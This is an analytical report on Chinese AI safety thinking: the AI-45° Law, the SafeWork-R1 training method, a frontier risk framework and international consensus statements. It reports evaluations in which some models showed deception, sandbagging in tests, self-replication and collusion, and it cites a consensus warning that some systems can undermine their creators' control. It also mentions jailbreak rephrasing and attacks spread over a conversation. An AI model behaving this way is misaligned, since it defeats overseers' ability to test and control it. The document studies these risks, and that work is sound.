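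Shanghai AI Laboratory ran into a similar problem when it tested 18 models under the law's guidance and sorted them into green, yellow and red risk zones. The lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) gives the weakest model on each capability test a 0 and the strongest a 1, with the others in proportion between them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores ran from 25.2 to 77.8 percent. DeepSeek-V3 scored 69.7 percent, or 0.85 on the adjusted scale. If a new model scored 95 percent, DeepSeek-V3 would drop to 0.64 with the same test score. This method can rank models tested together, but it can't show whether AI as a whole has kept to the 45° line over several years.

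Sun and colleagues report that leading models score much higher on capability than on safety, and treat this as evidence of the imbalance. The gap may well be real, but a capability score of 80 cannot be compared directly with a safety score of 60 unless someone has first shown that a point means the same on both scales.

The two axes are also hard to tell apart. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 standard tests, then checked how closely the models' ranking on various safety tests followed their ranking on capability. MT-Bench, a conversation test that developers used to measure alignment, had a 78.7 percent correlation with capability, higher than the 67.5 percent average correlation among ordinary capability tests. MT-Bench was therefore largely another capability test. A developer who measured safety with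 such a test could move up the 45° line just by building bigger models.

Those models are old now, and Ren and colleagues did not find the same pattern on every safety test. Their method is still useful for checking claims about the law. *SafeWork-R1* (2025) presents the laboratory's own model as achieving the AI-45° Law by improving safety and capability together. Checking that claim would mean asking how much of the safety gain a more capable model would have shown anyway.

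The Chinese concept of *anquan* makes the vertical axis even harder to define. In his talk, Zhou mentioned data leaks, forged content, discrimination, threats to jobs and, as a more distant risk, loss of control. Under China's national standard for generative AI, a model also counts as safer if it refuses to help with subversion. A developer could therefore improve its average score by working on political content while making no progress on loss of control.

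### A choice of units that would give the line a meaning

It is possible to choose units that make 45 degrees mean something definite. Let one step to the right be a tenfold increase in the damage that a failure could do, and one step upwards a tenfold fall in the chance of a failure. Expected damage is the potential damage multiplied by the chance that it happens:

expected damage = potential damage × probability of failure

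On a 45-degree path, the first term grows tenfold whenever the second shrinks to a tenth, so expected damage stays the same. Expected damage grows below the line and shrinks above it. This fits fairly well with the intuition behind the law, which is that a more powerful system has to be more reliable.

The AI-45° Law leaves much open. Constant risk is acceptable only if the risk was acceptable to begin with. If people use AI ten times as often, total expected damage rises tenfold even on a perfect 45-degree path. For the gravest dangers, nobody can yet measure either quantity with any confidence. For example, the chance that a future system will escape human control cannot be estimated from a list of past failures.

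### The law as a guide to priorities

The best reply to these objections is that the law is a guide to priorities and does not need units. Zhou's own argument supports that reading. At the 2024 conference he said that only 1 percent of investment went to AI safety, according to China Daily's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024), though he did not explain how he arrived at the figure. If it is even roughly right, the imbalance is clear without measuring an exact angle.

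On this reading, the law still rules out spending generation after generation on capability and leaving safety for later. It also rules out defending a much more powerful model solely on the grounds that it is slightly safer than the last one. The law conflicts with science minister Yin Hejun's slogan that "development is the greatest security", which would count every gain in capability as a gain in safety too, so that the imbalance that worried Zhou could not exist by definition.

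As a guide to priorities, the AI-45° Law cannot be used to decide whether a particular model should be released. Zhou allowed for short-term fluctuations without saying how long they could last, so a developer whose safety work has fallen behind can always describe the gap as temporary. The law also does not set a minimum share of spending for safety, whereas the IDAIS scientists had set theirs at one third.

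*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) presents an economic model of how fast to develop AI, in which a laboratory divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. A regulator can set rules for that division. Such rules would be much easier to check than an angle because computing power can be measured, but equal shares would not guarantee equal progress. A month of computing may do much more for capability than for safety, or the reverse, and the paper treats the productivity of safety research as uncertain.

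### Whether AI can be too safe

The 2024 paper's warning lines are all on the side of the diagonal where capability has outrun safety. The Chinese state media article *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (Xinhua Silk Road, 2025) adds a limit on the other side, saying that development should not remain below *or above* 45 degrees for long because this would hinder development and industrial use.

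Before Xinhua's report, Zhou had already warned against staying above the line in his July 2024 talk, as 郜 and colleagues reported at the time. Sun and colleagues repeated the warning in 2025, writing that rising above the line "may unnecessarily stall innovation". The two-sided version therefore appeared both before and after the paper, but the reason given for it changed. In the Chinese report of the talk, the harm to development and industry comes directly after the warning against staying above the line and seems to refer to it. Xinhua's English sentence applies that harm to being either above or below the line, so it presents neglecting safety as bad for industry and does not mention catastrophe.

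The second side brings the law closer to the government's formula of "equal emphasis" on development and security. It also lets companies argue against strict safety rules by claiming that the rules would push AI above the line. Because the law has no units, a regulator would struggle to confirm or refute that claim.

The two-sided law is, however, compatible with a pause in AI development under the conditions Zhou described, though he did not call for one. He placed the whole field below the 45° line, with safety behind capability. During a pause, capability would stay still while safety work continued, so the path on the chart would go straight up, back towards the line. A pause would conflict with the law only if it continued long after safety had caught up.

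### Thresholds and faster safety work

Yang and colleagues say that their approach extends the Responsible Scaling Policy of Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. When their paper appeared, the policy committed the company to having specified safeguards in place before going further if tests showed that a model had reached a certain dangerous capability, such as giving substantial help with biological weapons. The yellow line plays a similar role as an early warning that calls for more caution.

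The law goes further than an if-then policy in one respect, because safety should improve continuously, even against dangers for which nobody has written a threshold, while an if-then policy requires nothing new until a model reaches one. In most other respects the law is weaker. Each threshold applies to one danger, whereas the law combines all dangers into a single safety level. A model with a high average could therefore be on the diagonal and still be able to help someone make a pathogen. A weak model with almost no safeguards would be far below the diagonal, even though it might be able to do little harm.

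Company thresholds also have measurement problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that developers' safety frameworks differ in how they define risk tiers and thresholds, how often they test, and how much margin they leave between a test result and the threshold. Some provide for deleting a model's weights in response, while others provide only for pausing development. But because developers have published these frameworks, an outsider can ask whether a company ran the test it promised and what it did with the result. To apply the AI-45° Law, an outsider would first have to choose the test, the scale and how long a "temporary" deviation can last.

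Another alternative is to speed up technical work that improves safety more than capability, which Ren and colleagues call "differential safety progress". Unlike the law, this proposal has no ideal angle and no upper limit. For example, it favours research that makes models harder to attack without making them much more powerful. Ren and colleagues recommend that researchers report how closely each new safety benchmark correlates with capability, so that others can see whether it measures anything else.

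As long as safety is behind, the two-sided law and differential progress recommend much the same thing, because the only way back to the diagonal is for safety to improve faster. Once safety catches up, developers following the two-sided law should let capability grow at the same pace, while those following differential progress could keep improving safety faster for as long as the risk remained too high. The case for doing so depends on how dangerous AI would be on the diagonal, which cannot be determined from the AI-45° Law alone. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* limits the hazard itself, which depends on both capability and safety knowledge, so a laboratory in its model may have to wait even when its safety work is keeping pace.

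## Inherently safe AI, 2025 to 2026: the concept and the systems built on it

The AI-45° Law does not specify how developers should make safety keep pace with capability. Since 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory has proposed doing this through inherently safe AI, whose safety comes from the model's design and training rather than from filters and patches added afterwards. In English, Zhou Bowen uses "make AI safe" for building a capable model and securing it later, and "make safe AI" for building the safety in. Sun and colleagues describe "Make Safe AI" as designing systems to be "safe by construction".

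The argument for inherently safe AI starts from the limits of fixing flaws one at a time. A chatbot may refuse to explain how to make a poison but give the recipe when someone asks for it as a poem. If the developer blocks poems about poison, the next attacker can ask for a play. In Global Times' *Trustworthiness key battleground in next phase of AI devt*, Dong Yinpeng, chief scientist of the Chinese AI safety company Fangcun AI, calls this approach increasingly inadequate, because more capable models bring new weaknesses and each failure can do more damage. Dong has a commercial interest in the subject, but people who don't sell safety products share his view. He Jifeng of East China Normal University told a Shanghai forum that developers should build trustworthiness into the whole research process. In January 2026 the government think tank CAICT wrote that the industry would grow sustainably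 only if it embedded a "safety core" in the "flywheel" of development.

In 2026, Zhou took the argument to *China Cyberspace*, the CAC's official magazine. He complained that companies build models first and add guardrails later, according to Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026). The CAC was evidently willing to print this criticism, but that does not make Zhou's view CAC policy, since a magazine that the CAC supervises had also published science minister Yin Hejun's nearly opposite slogan.

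### What "inherent" promises

The Chinese word translated as "inherently" is *neisheng* (内生), literally "born within". It is also the usual Chinese translation of "endogenous", the term used in the 2024 paper on the AI-45° Law. Sun and colleagues use "intrinsic safety". "Endogenous" only describes where the safety comes from, while "inherently safe" sounds like an assurance that the system cannot do serious harm.

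Some Chinese specialists use *neisheng* for AI's flaws. Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, told a cybersecurity meeting in Chengdu in January 2026 that generative AI has an "endogenous defect" (内生缺陷), according to 马's article *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防*. He argued that AI runs on computers and operating systems whose designers can never remove every vulnerability, so nobody can define the exact limits within which AI is secure. The same article cites OpenAI research as mathematical proof that false answers follow from the statistical nature of training data and will never disappear entirely. If Wu is right, training can make chatbots fail less often but cannot make today's kind of chatbot inherently safe in the strong sense. In English, too, "inherent" can describe a danger, as in Xi Jinping's 2026 phrase "inherent and secondary risks".

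Chemical engineers define inherent safety more strictly. An "inherently safer" plant removes a hazard, for example by storing less of a toxic gas, whereas an ordinary plant contains it with alarms and valves. The closest equivalent in AI would be a model that never learned how to make a nerve agent because its developer left the relevant texts out of the training data. Shanghai AI Laboratory's best-known attempt at inherently safe AI does not work this way.

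### How the laboratory trained SafeWork-R1

The laboratory presented SafeWork-R1 in July 2025. It is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, and it accepts both text and images. The laboratory started with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a finished open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further to make it safer. Starting with a capable model and then making it safer is close to the sequence Zhou criticises, except that the new behaviour is in the model's weights and not in a separate filter.

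Most of that further training was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Something has to do the scoring. For this the laboratory trained three "verifiers", which are themselves AI models:

- The safety verifier learned from examples that human annotators had sorted into six classes, including "unsafe" and "unnecessary refusal". The laboratory added 20,000 harmless questions to the 45,000 main examples to discourage excessive caution.
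- The value verifier judges whether an answer is good or bad in morally difficult situations. It learned from about 80,000 examples, which the team built around conflicts of values that GPT-4o had written.
- The knowledge verifier scores answers to science and mathematics questions. It marks down correct answers that look like lucky guesses.

*SafeWork-R1* describes four rounds of training. In the first, the team trained the model to imitate worked solutions, many of which came from stronger AI models. The team kept a mathematical or programming solution only if a program or another AI model confirmed the result. If a problem included a picture, the team described the important details in text so that a text-only model could solve it.

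Reinforcement learning followed, with general ability first and then safety, values and general ability together. The team chose this order because a model tends to lose its safety training when it goes on to learn more complex tasks. Each answer earned a combined reward:

total reward = w₁ × visual focus + w₂ × helpfulness + w₃ × format + w₄ × task

"Visual focus" rewards attention to the important parts of an image, and "format" rewards giving the reasoning before the answer. The "task" term rewards answers that are harmless, ethical, factual and faithful to the instructions. The weights (w) are similar so that no single term dominates.

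Training makes an answer more or less likely depending on its advantage, which is its reward minus the average for the same question. If answers to a request for bomb-making instructions earn 0.5 on average, a refusal that earns 0.9 has an advantage of +0.4 and becomes more likely, while an answer that complies and earns 0.1 has an advantage of −0.4 and becomes less likely. The algorithm limits how much a single update can gain from changing the odds of an answer, and penalises the model for drifting too far from its previous version. The team also disguised unsafe questions with synonyms and altered sentence structures to teach the model to recognise them in unfamiliar wording.

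The third round encouraged shorter reasoning, because reasoning models often write dangerous material before the answer even when the answer itself is safe. For each general question, the algorithm sorted the sampled answers by length and gave the shorter half a small bonus. According to the laboratory, a model with this training also did better on tests of safety and values than one without it.

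In the last round, the model learned to search for information and state how confident it was. Whenever the model's reliability fell below a target of 0.9, the algorithm gave reliability more weight in the reward. This produced one of the paper's clearer gains. Across four tests of factual knowledge, the average share of confident wrong answers fell from 43 percent for the base model to 8 percent, while accuracy rose from 26 to 43 percent.

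The laboratory also built checks that run while the model answers. At each step the model generates four possible continuations. Three scoring models rate each one for safety, values and knowledge, and another component weights the ratings according to the request. For a dangerous request the weights might be 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. A refusal rated 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 would then score 0.83, and the system would select it over a helpful but harmful sentence rated 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, which would score 0.28.

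On the laboratory's own set of 1,000 safety prompts, these checks raised the score from 77.1 to 93.8. The scoring models are separate from the model that writes the answer, so anyone who ran SafeWork-R1's weights alone would lose them. In the 2024 paper's terms, they look more like exogenous than endogenous protection.

### The results and who designed the tests

| Test (scores in percent, higher is better) | Base model | SafeWork-R1 | Best other model tested |
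|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four safety tests | 63.4 | 89.2 | 84.1 (GPT-4.1) |
| SIUO, one of the four | 38.2 | 90.5 | 92.9 (GPT-4.1) |
| FLAMES, hostile prompts in Chinese | 39.1 | 65.3 | 38.1 (Claude Opus 4) |
| Attacks in a single message | 79.4 | 95.4 | 95.7 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Attacks spread over a conversation | 60.6 | 90.2 | 81.0 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Average of five knowledge and reasoning tests | 61.2 | 68.9 | 84.2 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
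| IF-Eval, following exact instructions | 86.3 | 74.9 | not reported |

SafeWork-R1 improved on its base model in all four safety tests. The laboratory advertises an average safety improvement of 46.54 percent relative to the base model's scores, which is a rise of 25.8 percentage points in the average of the four tests. Half of that rise came from SIUO, a test in which a harmless question and a harmless picture become dangerous in combination. The model also accepted 99.2 percent of harmless questions that merely sound alarming, up from 91.2 percent, so it did not become safer by refusing everything.

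In one published example of what these tests measure, a user asks how to improve their balance on a snowboard and attaches a picture of someone doing a trick in a city. SafeWork-R1 gives the advice and adds a warning about snowboarding in urban areas. The warning is useful, but it addresses a very different risk from loss of control. In this paper, the laboratory uses "safety" to cover values and trustworthiness as well.

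The capability results are more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. The average score on knowledge and reasoning rose by 7.7 points, but the score for following exact instructions fell by 11.4. The laboratory calls this "no significant drop", although the failure rate nearly doubled, from 13.7 to 25.1 percent. The laboratory trained the model separately on mathematics, logic and general knowledge, so the gains don't show that safety training made it more capable. The more modest but still worthwhile result is that one training programme can raise most safety and capability scores.

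FLAMES and MM-SafetyBench, two of the four safety tests, list authors whose names also appear on the SafeWork-R1 team. Laboratories often use their own tests, and the model also gained 21 points on MSSBench, which Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, and others designed. A bigger problem is that the laboratory chose the risk categories in the safety verifier's training data to be consistent with the evaluation benchmarks. The high scores are therefore better evidence of how the model handles dangers covered in training than of how it handles unforeseen ones.

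The attack results are also less reliable because the laboratory used its own safety verifier to judge whether answers were harmless. This verifier had also scored answers during training, so SafeWork-R1, unlike its competitors, had been trained to satisfy it. When the team read some of the conversations, they found harmful content to which the verifier had not given a high harm score. The 90.2 percent for longer conversations is probably too high, and the lead over Claude may be smaller than it looks.

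The laboratory also looked for signs of safety inside the model. It measured mutual information, a statistic for how much one thing reveals about another, between the model's internal state and a safe reference answer. The statistic jumped at certain words, such as "remember" and "avoid", which the team calls safety "aha moments". But a safe reference answer is likely to contain cautious language, so cautious words would be expected to help predict it. On Zhou's own Causal Ladder, this is only association. Intervention would mean suppressing those internal signals and seeing whether the model became less safe.

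In a study with usable data from 237 participants, people talked to SafeWork-R1 and four other models about subjects such as self-harm, discrimination and fairness. The laboratory concluded from the transcripts that its model, unlike the others, "never" deceives. Ordinary conversations are weak evidence for this claim because they give a model little reason to deceive.

### What would show that safety is inherent

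Better scores after training show that the training worked on those tests. If safety is part of how a model is built, it should also survive attempts to remove it, attacks invented after training ended, and large increases in the model's ability.

Attempts to remove a model's safety matter most for open-weight models, because their users can retrain them. A tester could train SafeWork-R1 on harmful question-and-answer pairs and count how many it takes before the model complies with dangerous requests. If the number were about the same as for ordinary Qwen, the extra safety would be superficial, however well the model performed on benchmarks. *SafeWork-R1* reports no such test.

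There is some evidence that SafeWork-R1 can resist new attacks. It did well against published methods of manipulating a model over a long conversation, including types of attack that its base model resisted only 39 percent of the time. A stronger test would use a different judge and attacks that outsiders devised after the laboratory had finished training.

The laboratory's own experience is discouraging about whether safety lasts as a model grows more capable. It trained for general ability before safety because safety tends to fade when a model later learns harder tasks. Safety that later training in mathematics can erode is not inherent in any strong sense. The laboratory worked around the problem by continuing to train for safety alongside general ability, but this remedy is unavailable to a developer whose users train the model further themselves. The same method also improved three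 other models, with between 7 and 78 billion parameters. That is good evidence that the method works on different models of about the same generation, but it does not show that safety lasts as a single model grows more capable.

The most ambitious version of the idea outside China is "guaranteed safe AI", which David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed in 2024. Their design needs a mathematical model of the world in which the AI acts, a precise definition of safety, and a verifier that produces a proof, or at least a calculated limit on the chance of failure. SafeWork-R1's verifiers are instead neural networks that assess text, and they can be wrong. The guarantee in the 2024 proposal is only as good as the model of the world behind it, and nobody has an adequate model for a chatbot that talks to the public about any subject.

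Sun and colleagues write that safety should be an ability that keeps adapting as the system and its surroundings change, not a "one-time guarantee". This is easier to achieve than proof but much harder to check, because a developer can always say the system will adapt to its latest failure. Sun and colleagues do put mathematically verified safety at the top of their ladder, and He Jifeng also wants developers to use formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that software does what it should.

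In practice, the inherently safe AI approach differs little from what foreign companies do. American developers also use reinforcement learning to build refusals and values into their models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched SafeWork-R1 against single-message attacks, though no one called it inherently safe. The comparison is inexact because people reach Claude through Anthropic's servers, where the company can add safeguards of its own. Many developers share the aim of "make safe AI", and SafeWork-R1 pursues it with a variation on widely used methods.

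### Sorting models into green, yellow and red

Every model needs a risk assessment, however it was trained. In 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published version 1.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework for this purpose, and in July the laboratory released a technical report that applied the framework to 18 models.

The framework breaks each danger down into the environment in which people use the model, the source of the threat, and the ability that makes the harm possible. For a biological attack, these might be a chatbot open to the public, a malicious user with some laboratory training, and the model's ability to work out why an experiment failed. An evaluator uses this analysis to define a red line, which is an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line, which is made up of realistic scenarios that could lead to that outcome.

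The two lines create green, yellow and red zones. A developer may release a green model normally and keep monitoring it. A yellow model needs stronger safeguards and controlled release. If a model is red, the developer should suspend development, release or both until it has reduced the risk. Unlike the AI-45° Law, the framework gives a model a separate rating for each danger.

| Risk area | What the tests asked models to do | Result, July 2025 |
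|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Break into servers to find hidden data; turn a software flaw into a working attack | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Find errors in laboratory procedures; answer or refuse hazardous questions | Yellow could not be ruled out for most models |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Change the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Most models yellow |
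| Deception and scheming | Stay honest under pressure; avoid deliberately underperforming in tests | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Develop AI without secretly pursuing a different goal | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Install a working copy of itself on other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
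| Collusion | Work with other AI agents to defraud people | No zone assigned |

None of the 18 models reached a red zone in any area. They came from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and included GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Shanghai AI Lab also found that newer models had gradually worse safety scores for cyberattack, persuasion and collusion. That decline supports Zhou's claim of an imbalance, regardless of the units used.

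The 18 models tested did not include SafeWork-R1 or any other model from the laboratory, which leaves a gap in the case for inherently safe AI. Some reasoning models had reached the yellow zone for deception and self-replication, and SafeWork-R1 is also a reasoning model. Running it and its base model through the same tests would have shown whether the laboratory's training reduces those risks or mainly improves answers to awkward questions.

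The ratings also date quickly. They cover models available by 10 July 2025, when none had crossed the yellow line for cyberattack. By the 2026 forum in Shanghai, Dong was telling Global Times that some models had already shown they could carry out attacks autonomously. The boundaries between zones are also matters of judgement. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds no stable scientific consensus in the field, so another competent team could draw the yellow line elsewhere and move several models across it.

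Foreign companies use a similar structure. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), twelve AI companies had published their own frameworks. Companies write these frameworks for models they control, so they can carry out a pause themselves, whereas a red rating from Shanghai AI Laboratory would only be advice. A publications page at Tsinghua University describes the laboratory's report as "adopted by international AI safety institutions" but does not name any.

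### Zhou's condition for handing over control

Closing the main forum of WAIC on 17 July 2026, Zhou turned from how developers build AI to how much people should let it do. He said that AI can act on people's behalf but cannot bear responsibility for them, and that people should never hand over agency to AI faster than they become able to verify it, according to 界面新闻's *周伯文：AI可以代表人行动，但不能代表人负责* (2026). On this principle, a company could let an AI agent prepare payments that an accountant checks one by one, but should not let the agent send thousands overnight until the company can reliably catch the wrong ones.

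This is a stricter rule than the AI-45° Law, which tolerates temporary deviations, because Zhou said "never". It is also easier to apply to a particular decision, because a company can ask what it is about to delegate and how it would notice a mistake. However carefully a developer has built safety into a model, the rule still requires people to check the model from outside before they rely on it, which limits what inherent safety can be used to justify.

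Two days later, *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文：中国在全球AI治理中展现大国担当* (范 and 江, 2026) reported a new comparison from Zhou. He said people used to see development and safety as a tug-of-war, but he now preferred to compare them to climbing a mountain, where each step up needs safe ground underfoot. Climbers should neither ignore danger to reach the summit nor stand still for the sake of safety. Like the AI-45° Law, the comparison includes both development and safety but gives no guidance on when to turn back.

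Zhou also distinguished between AI as a tool, which can attack computer networks or repair them, and AI as a "cognitive subject" that may develop unpredictably. He compared the second danger to a tiger cub that looks sweet when small but may turn on people once grown. The comparison suggests a limit to his laboratory's evidence, because a cub's good behaviour reveals little about the adult. In July 2025 the laboratory was demonstrating inherent safety on SafeWork-R1, a model well behind the most capable ones. It averaged 68.9 percent on the knowledge and reasoning tests, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 84.2.

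## How the concepts were presented abroad, September 2024 to August 2025

Researchers at Shanghai AI Laboratory had been describing their approach to foreign audiences for almost a year before the laboratory presented SafeWork-R1 in July 2025. Zhou Bowen reportedly spoke about it at a meeting in Venice in September 2024, and his colleague Lu Chaochao at one in Singapore in April 2025. Both meetings produced a joint text, so what the laboratory presented can be compared with what the participants agreed to in writing.

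### Venice, September 2024

The third IDAIS meeting took place in Venice from 5 to 8 September 2024, two months after Zhou proposed the AI-45° Law. The Safe AI Forum, which supports the dialogues, hosted it with the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the scientists discussed early-warning thresholds, AI safety institutes and ways to verify safety claims, then presented a joint statement to a group of policymakers.

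Xinhua Silk Road reported that Zhou gave a "special report" there on the laboratory's technology for trustworthy AI, and that it attracted "extensive attention" from foreign academics and companies. The organisers' summary does not mention the talk, but it covers topics rather than individual speeches, so he may well have given it. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* does not list Zhou as a signatory either, but it does list two of his researchers, Lu Chaochao and Yang Chao. Theirs are the first two names on the paper on the AI-45° Law, which appeared three months later.

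The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), by scientists at IDAIS, asked governments to register AI models, report incidents and agree on contingency plans for catastrophes. It proposed an international body to bring together national safety authorities, and countries that ignored the body's standards could lose access to markets. It also called for global funds for research on verification, so that states could check each other's claims about their AI systems.

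Developers would have to show their domestic authorities that their systems would not cross red lines such as those agreed in Beijing. An early-warning threshold is a level of capability at which a model might be close to a red line. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing, while developers of models above it would have to submit a "safety case", a quantitative analysis that would convince other scientists that the design is safe. Governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before the developer trained the model further or released it.

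These thresholds resemble the yellow line that Zhou had suggested in July, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). The signatories, however, wrote that they were building on voluntary commitments such as responsible scaling policies. Unlike the AI-45° Law, their proposal could stop the release of a particular model no matter how fast the developer's safety work was advancing. The statement does not mention the law or inherently safe AI by name.

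### The China AI Safety and Development Association

In 2024, several Chinese institutions wanted to become the country's AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues trace the idea to a June 2024 conference at BAAI, where Chinese panellists responded warmly to remarks by Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk. Over the following months, new organisations appeared in Beijing and Shanghai, along with websites that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. That September, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences showed a slide at the United Nations naming a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network".

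The network debuted publicly as CnAISDA in February 2025, at an official side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Andrew Yao heads, hosted the launch. The members include Tsinghua University, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), a research and services body under the industry ministry. CCID has little background in AI safety, and Singer and colleagues suggest it may provide administrative support or represent the development side.

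Yao, Zeng and Xue Lan are among its leading figures. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, does not appear on its website but has been its most visible advocate. She announced at another event in Paris, and in an article for the *South China Morning Post*, that CnAISDA was China's equivalent of the foreign institutes. That comparison is only partly right, as the position in June 2025 shows:

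| | CnAISDA | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Network of existing institutions | New organisation inside government |
| Staff and money | No separate staff, research teams or budget that Singer and colleagues could identify | Over 100 full-time staff and £50 million a year at its founding |
| Testing of models | None by the network, though some members test models | Tests advanced models itself |
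| Main work | Represents China abroad and advises the government | Testing, research and international contacts |

CnAISDA has no known power to demand access to a model or delay its release. Its listed address and telephone number belong to Tsinghua, and its website seems to exist only in English, which fits an organisation meant for foreign contacts. Like China, Canada, France and India divided the work among existing bodies. CnAISDA differs from the French and Indian institutes in its attention to catastrophic risks, which neither country stressed when announcing its institute.

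The government's role is partly unclear. Fu wrote that CnAISDA had "government support" but did not name the department. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues named the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, as a possible sponsor. A month later Huo Fupeng, the head of an NDRC research centre, told a Shanghai audience that several institutions had set up the network with government support. Concordia AI describes this as the first public confirmation by an official. Huo's statement is consistent with NDRC sponsorship but does not prove it.

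Singer and colleagues think Beijing supports the network mainly because it wants a place in international discussions. The network's name fits that reading, since "safety" comes before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. But the network also gave a stronger platform to people who had been warning about catastrophic AI risks for years, and the government could have chosen less outspoken representatives.

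At its launch in Paris, CnAISDA circulated six proposals for international cooperation, drawn largely from a joint Chinese and foreign dialogue. They closely resemble that dialogue's Venice statement, which Yao, Xue, Zeng and Fu had all signed five months earlier. Both texts call for scientific consensus on "risks and red lines", followed by early-warning thresholds, and describe cooperation as possible "despite geopolitical tensions". The excerpt that Singer and colleagues published mentions neither the AI-45° Law nor inherently safe AI, even though Shanghai AI Laboratory is a member of CnAISDA.

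CnAISDA's six proposals leave out the most demanding parts (safety cases, compulsory audits and penalties). They add two of Beijing's diplomatic aims, a central role for the United Nations and capacity building for developing countries. The English version proposes to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version proposes only early warning (预警) about them. The difference matters because a tester can check a model against a threshold, whereas "early warning" might mean only an alert after someone has noticed a problem.

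CnAISDA's first proposal was that the international community should be able to curb the "proliferation and operation of dangerous models". In her article, Fu defended open-source AI against Yoshua Bengio's warnings, arguing that openness makes problems easier to find even if it also makes misuse easier. Both positions are defensible, but because nobody can recall published weights, reconciling them would require somebody to decide before publication which models were too dangerous. CnAISDA did not say who would decide.

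CnAISDA's members also had unequal access to foreign partners. The United States had put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed organisations. But Singapore had worked with BAAI on red-teaming, and the UK institute had approached Chinese organisations.

### Singapore, April 2025

More than 100 experts from eleven countries attended the Singapore Conference on AI in April 2025 to agree on research priorities for keeping general-purpose AI under control, according to The Decoder's *100 experts call for more research into the control of AI systems* (2025). Lu Chaochao joined the panel "The Spectrum of AI Risks" in the session on risk assessment. Xinhua reported that he told participants about the AI-45° Law and worked with "top experts from multiple countries" to clarify research directions. Xinhua did not name those experts or quote any of them on the AI-45° Law.

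The conference produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, dated 8 May 2025. The chapter on risk assessment, the subject of Lu's session, covers audits and benchmarks, forecasts of AI's effects, secure facilities for evaluation, and tests for dangerous capabilities and loss of control. A second chapter, on developing trustworthy, secure and reliable systems, begins with how developers specify what a system is for. Shanghai AI Laboratory works on several of these subjects, but many other research groups do too, so the overlap is weak evidence that Lu influenced the text.

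In the risk chapter, the Singapore participants made metrology, the science of measurement, a priority for research on AI risk. Zhou's AI-45° Law has no units, so it would need this work before anyone could apply it precisely.

### The Shanghai Consensus

The next IDAIS meeting took place in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025, just before WAIC. This time Shanghai AI Laboratory co-hosted it with the Safe AI Forum and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Zhou, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, Yao, Xue and Fu attended. They discussed AI systems that deceive people and might escape human control.

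Earlier IDAIS statements had described such dangers mostly as future risks. The new one, which became known as the Shanghai Consensus, warns that some AI systems already have the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. It makes three requests (Geopolitechs, 2025). Developers should test models thoroughly before release, have outsiders assess them, and tell the authorities if a model becomes able, for example, to help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons. Countries should agree on red lines that others can verify, with an international body to coordinate their safety authorities. Scientists and developers should invest in AI that is "safe by design".

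That last request matches the laboratory's ideas more closely than anything else in these international texts. IDAIS describes it as making systems safe from the start rather than adding safety later, which is almost exactly how Zhou explains "make safe AI". Lu and Fu Jie, another researcher from the laboratory, signed the statement, and as a host the laboratory had a good opportunity to argue for the idea.

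But the request in the Shanghai Consensus could easily have originated outside the laboratory. Bengio and Russell, who also signed, had proposed "guaranteed safe AI" in 2024, before the laboratory began promoting inherently safe AI. Engineers in other fields had been designing for safety long before either proposal. The summaries by IDAIS, Concordia AI and Geopolitechs do not credit the laboratory. The Shanghai Consensus therefore shows that the laboratory and prominent foreign scientists shared an aim, but its wording and list of signatories do not show whether either side persuaded the other.

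Two signatories, Wei Kai and Hu Naying, came from CAICT, the government think tank. As with the Beijing red lines, their signatures did not commit the government. After the meeting, the scientists took the statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives, but the organisers reported no promises from them.

### WAIC 2025

Premier Li Qiang said in a speech at the opening of WAIC on 26 July that people should always control AI, and called for more agreement on balancing development and safety. He also proposed the organisation that became WAICO. According to Concordia AI, the published summary of his speech contained little new on safety compared with what he said at the 2024 conference.

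The larger change was in the programme. CnAISDA organised a three-hour plenary on development and safety, WAIC's first main session explicitly about safety. Hinton, Bengio and Yao took part. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people might misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In the opening forum, the engineer Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the party's Politburo on AI in April, said that systems in charge of their own training could exceed human control. Across the conference, though, the number of forums on safety and governance barely changed, from 15 in 2024 to 16.

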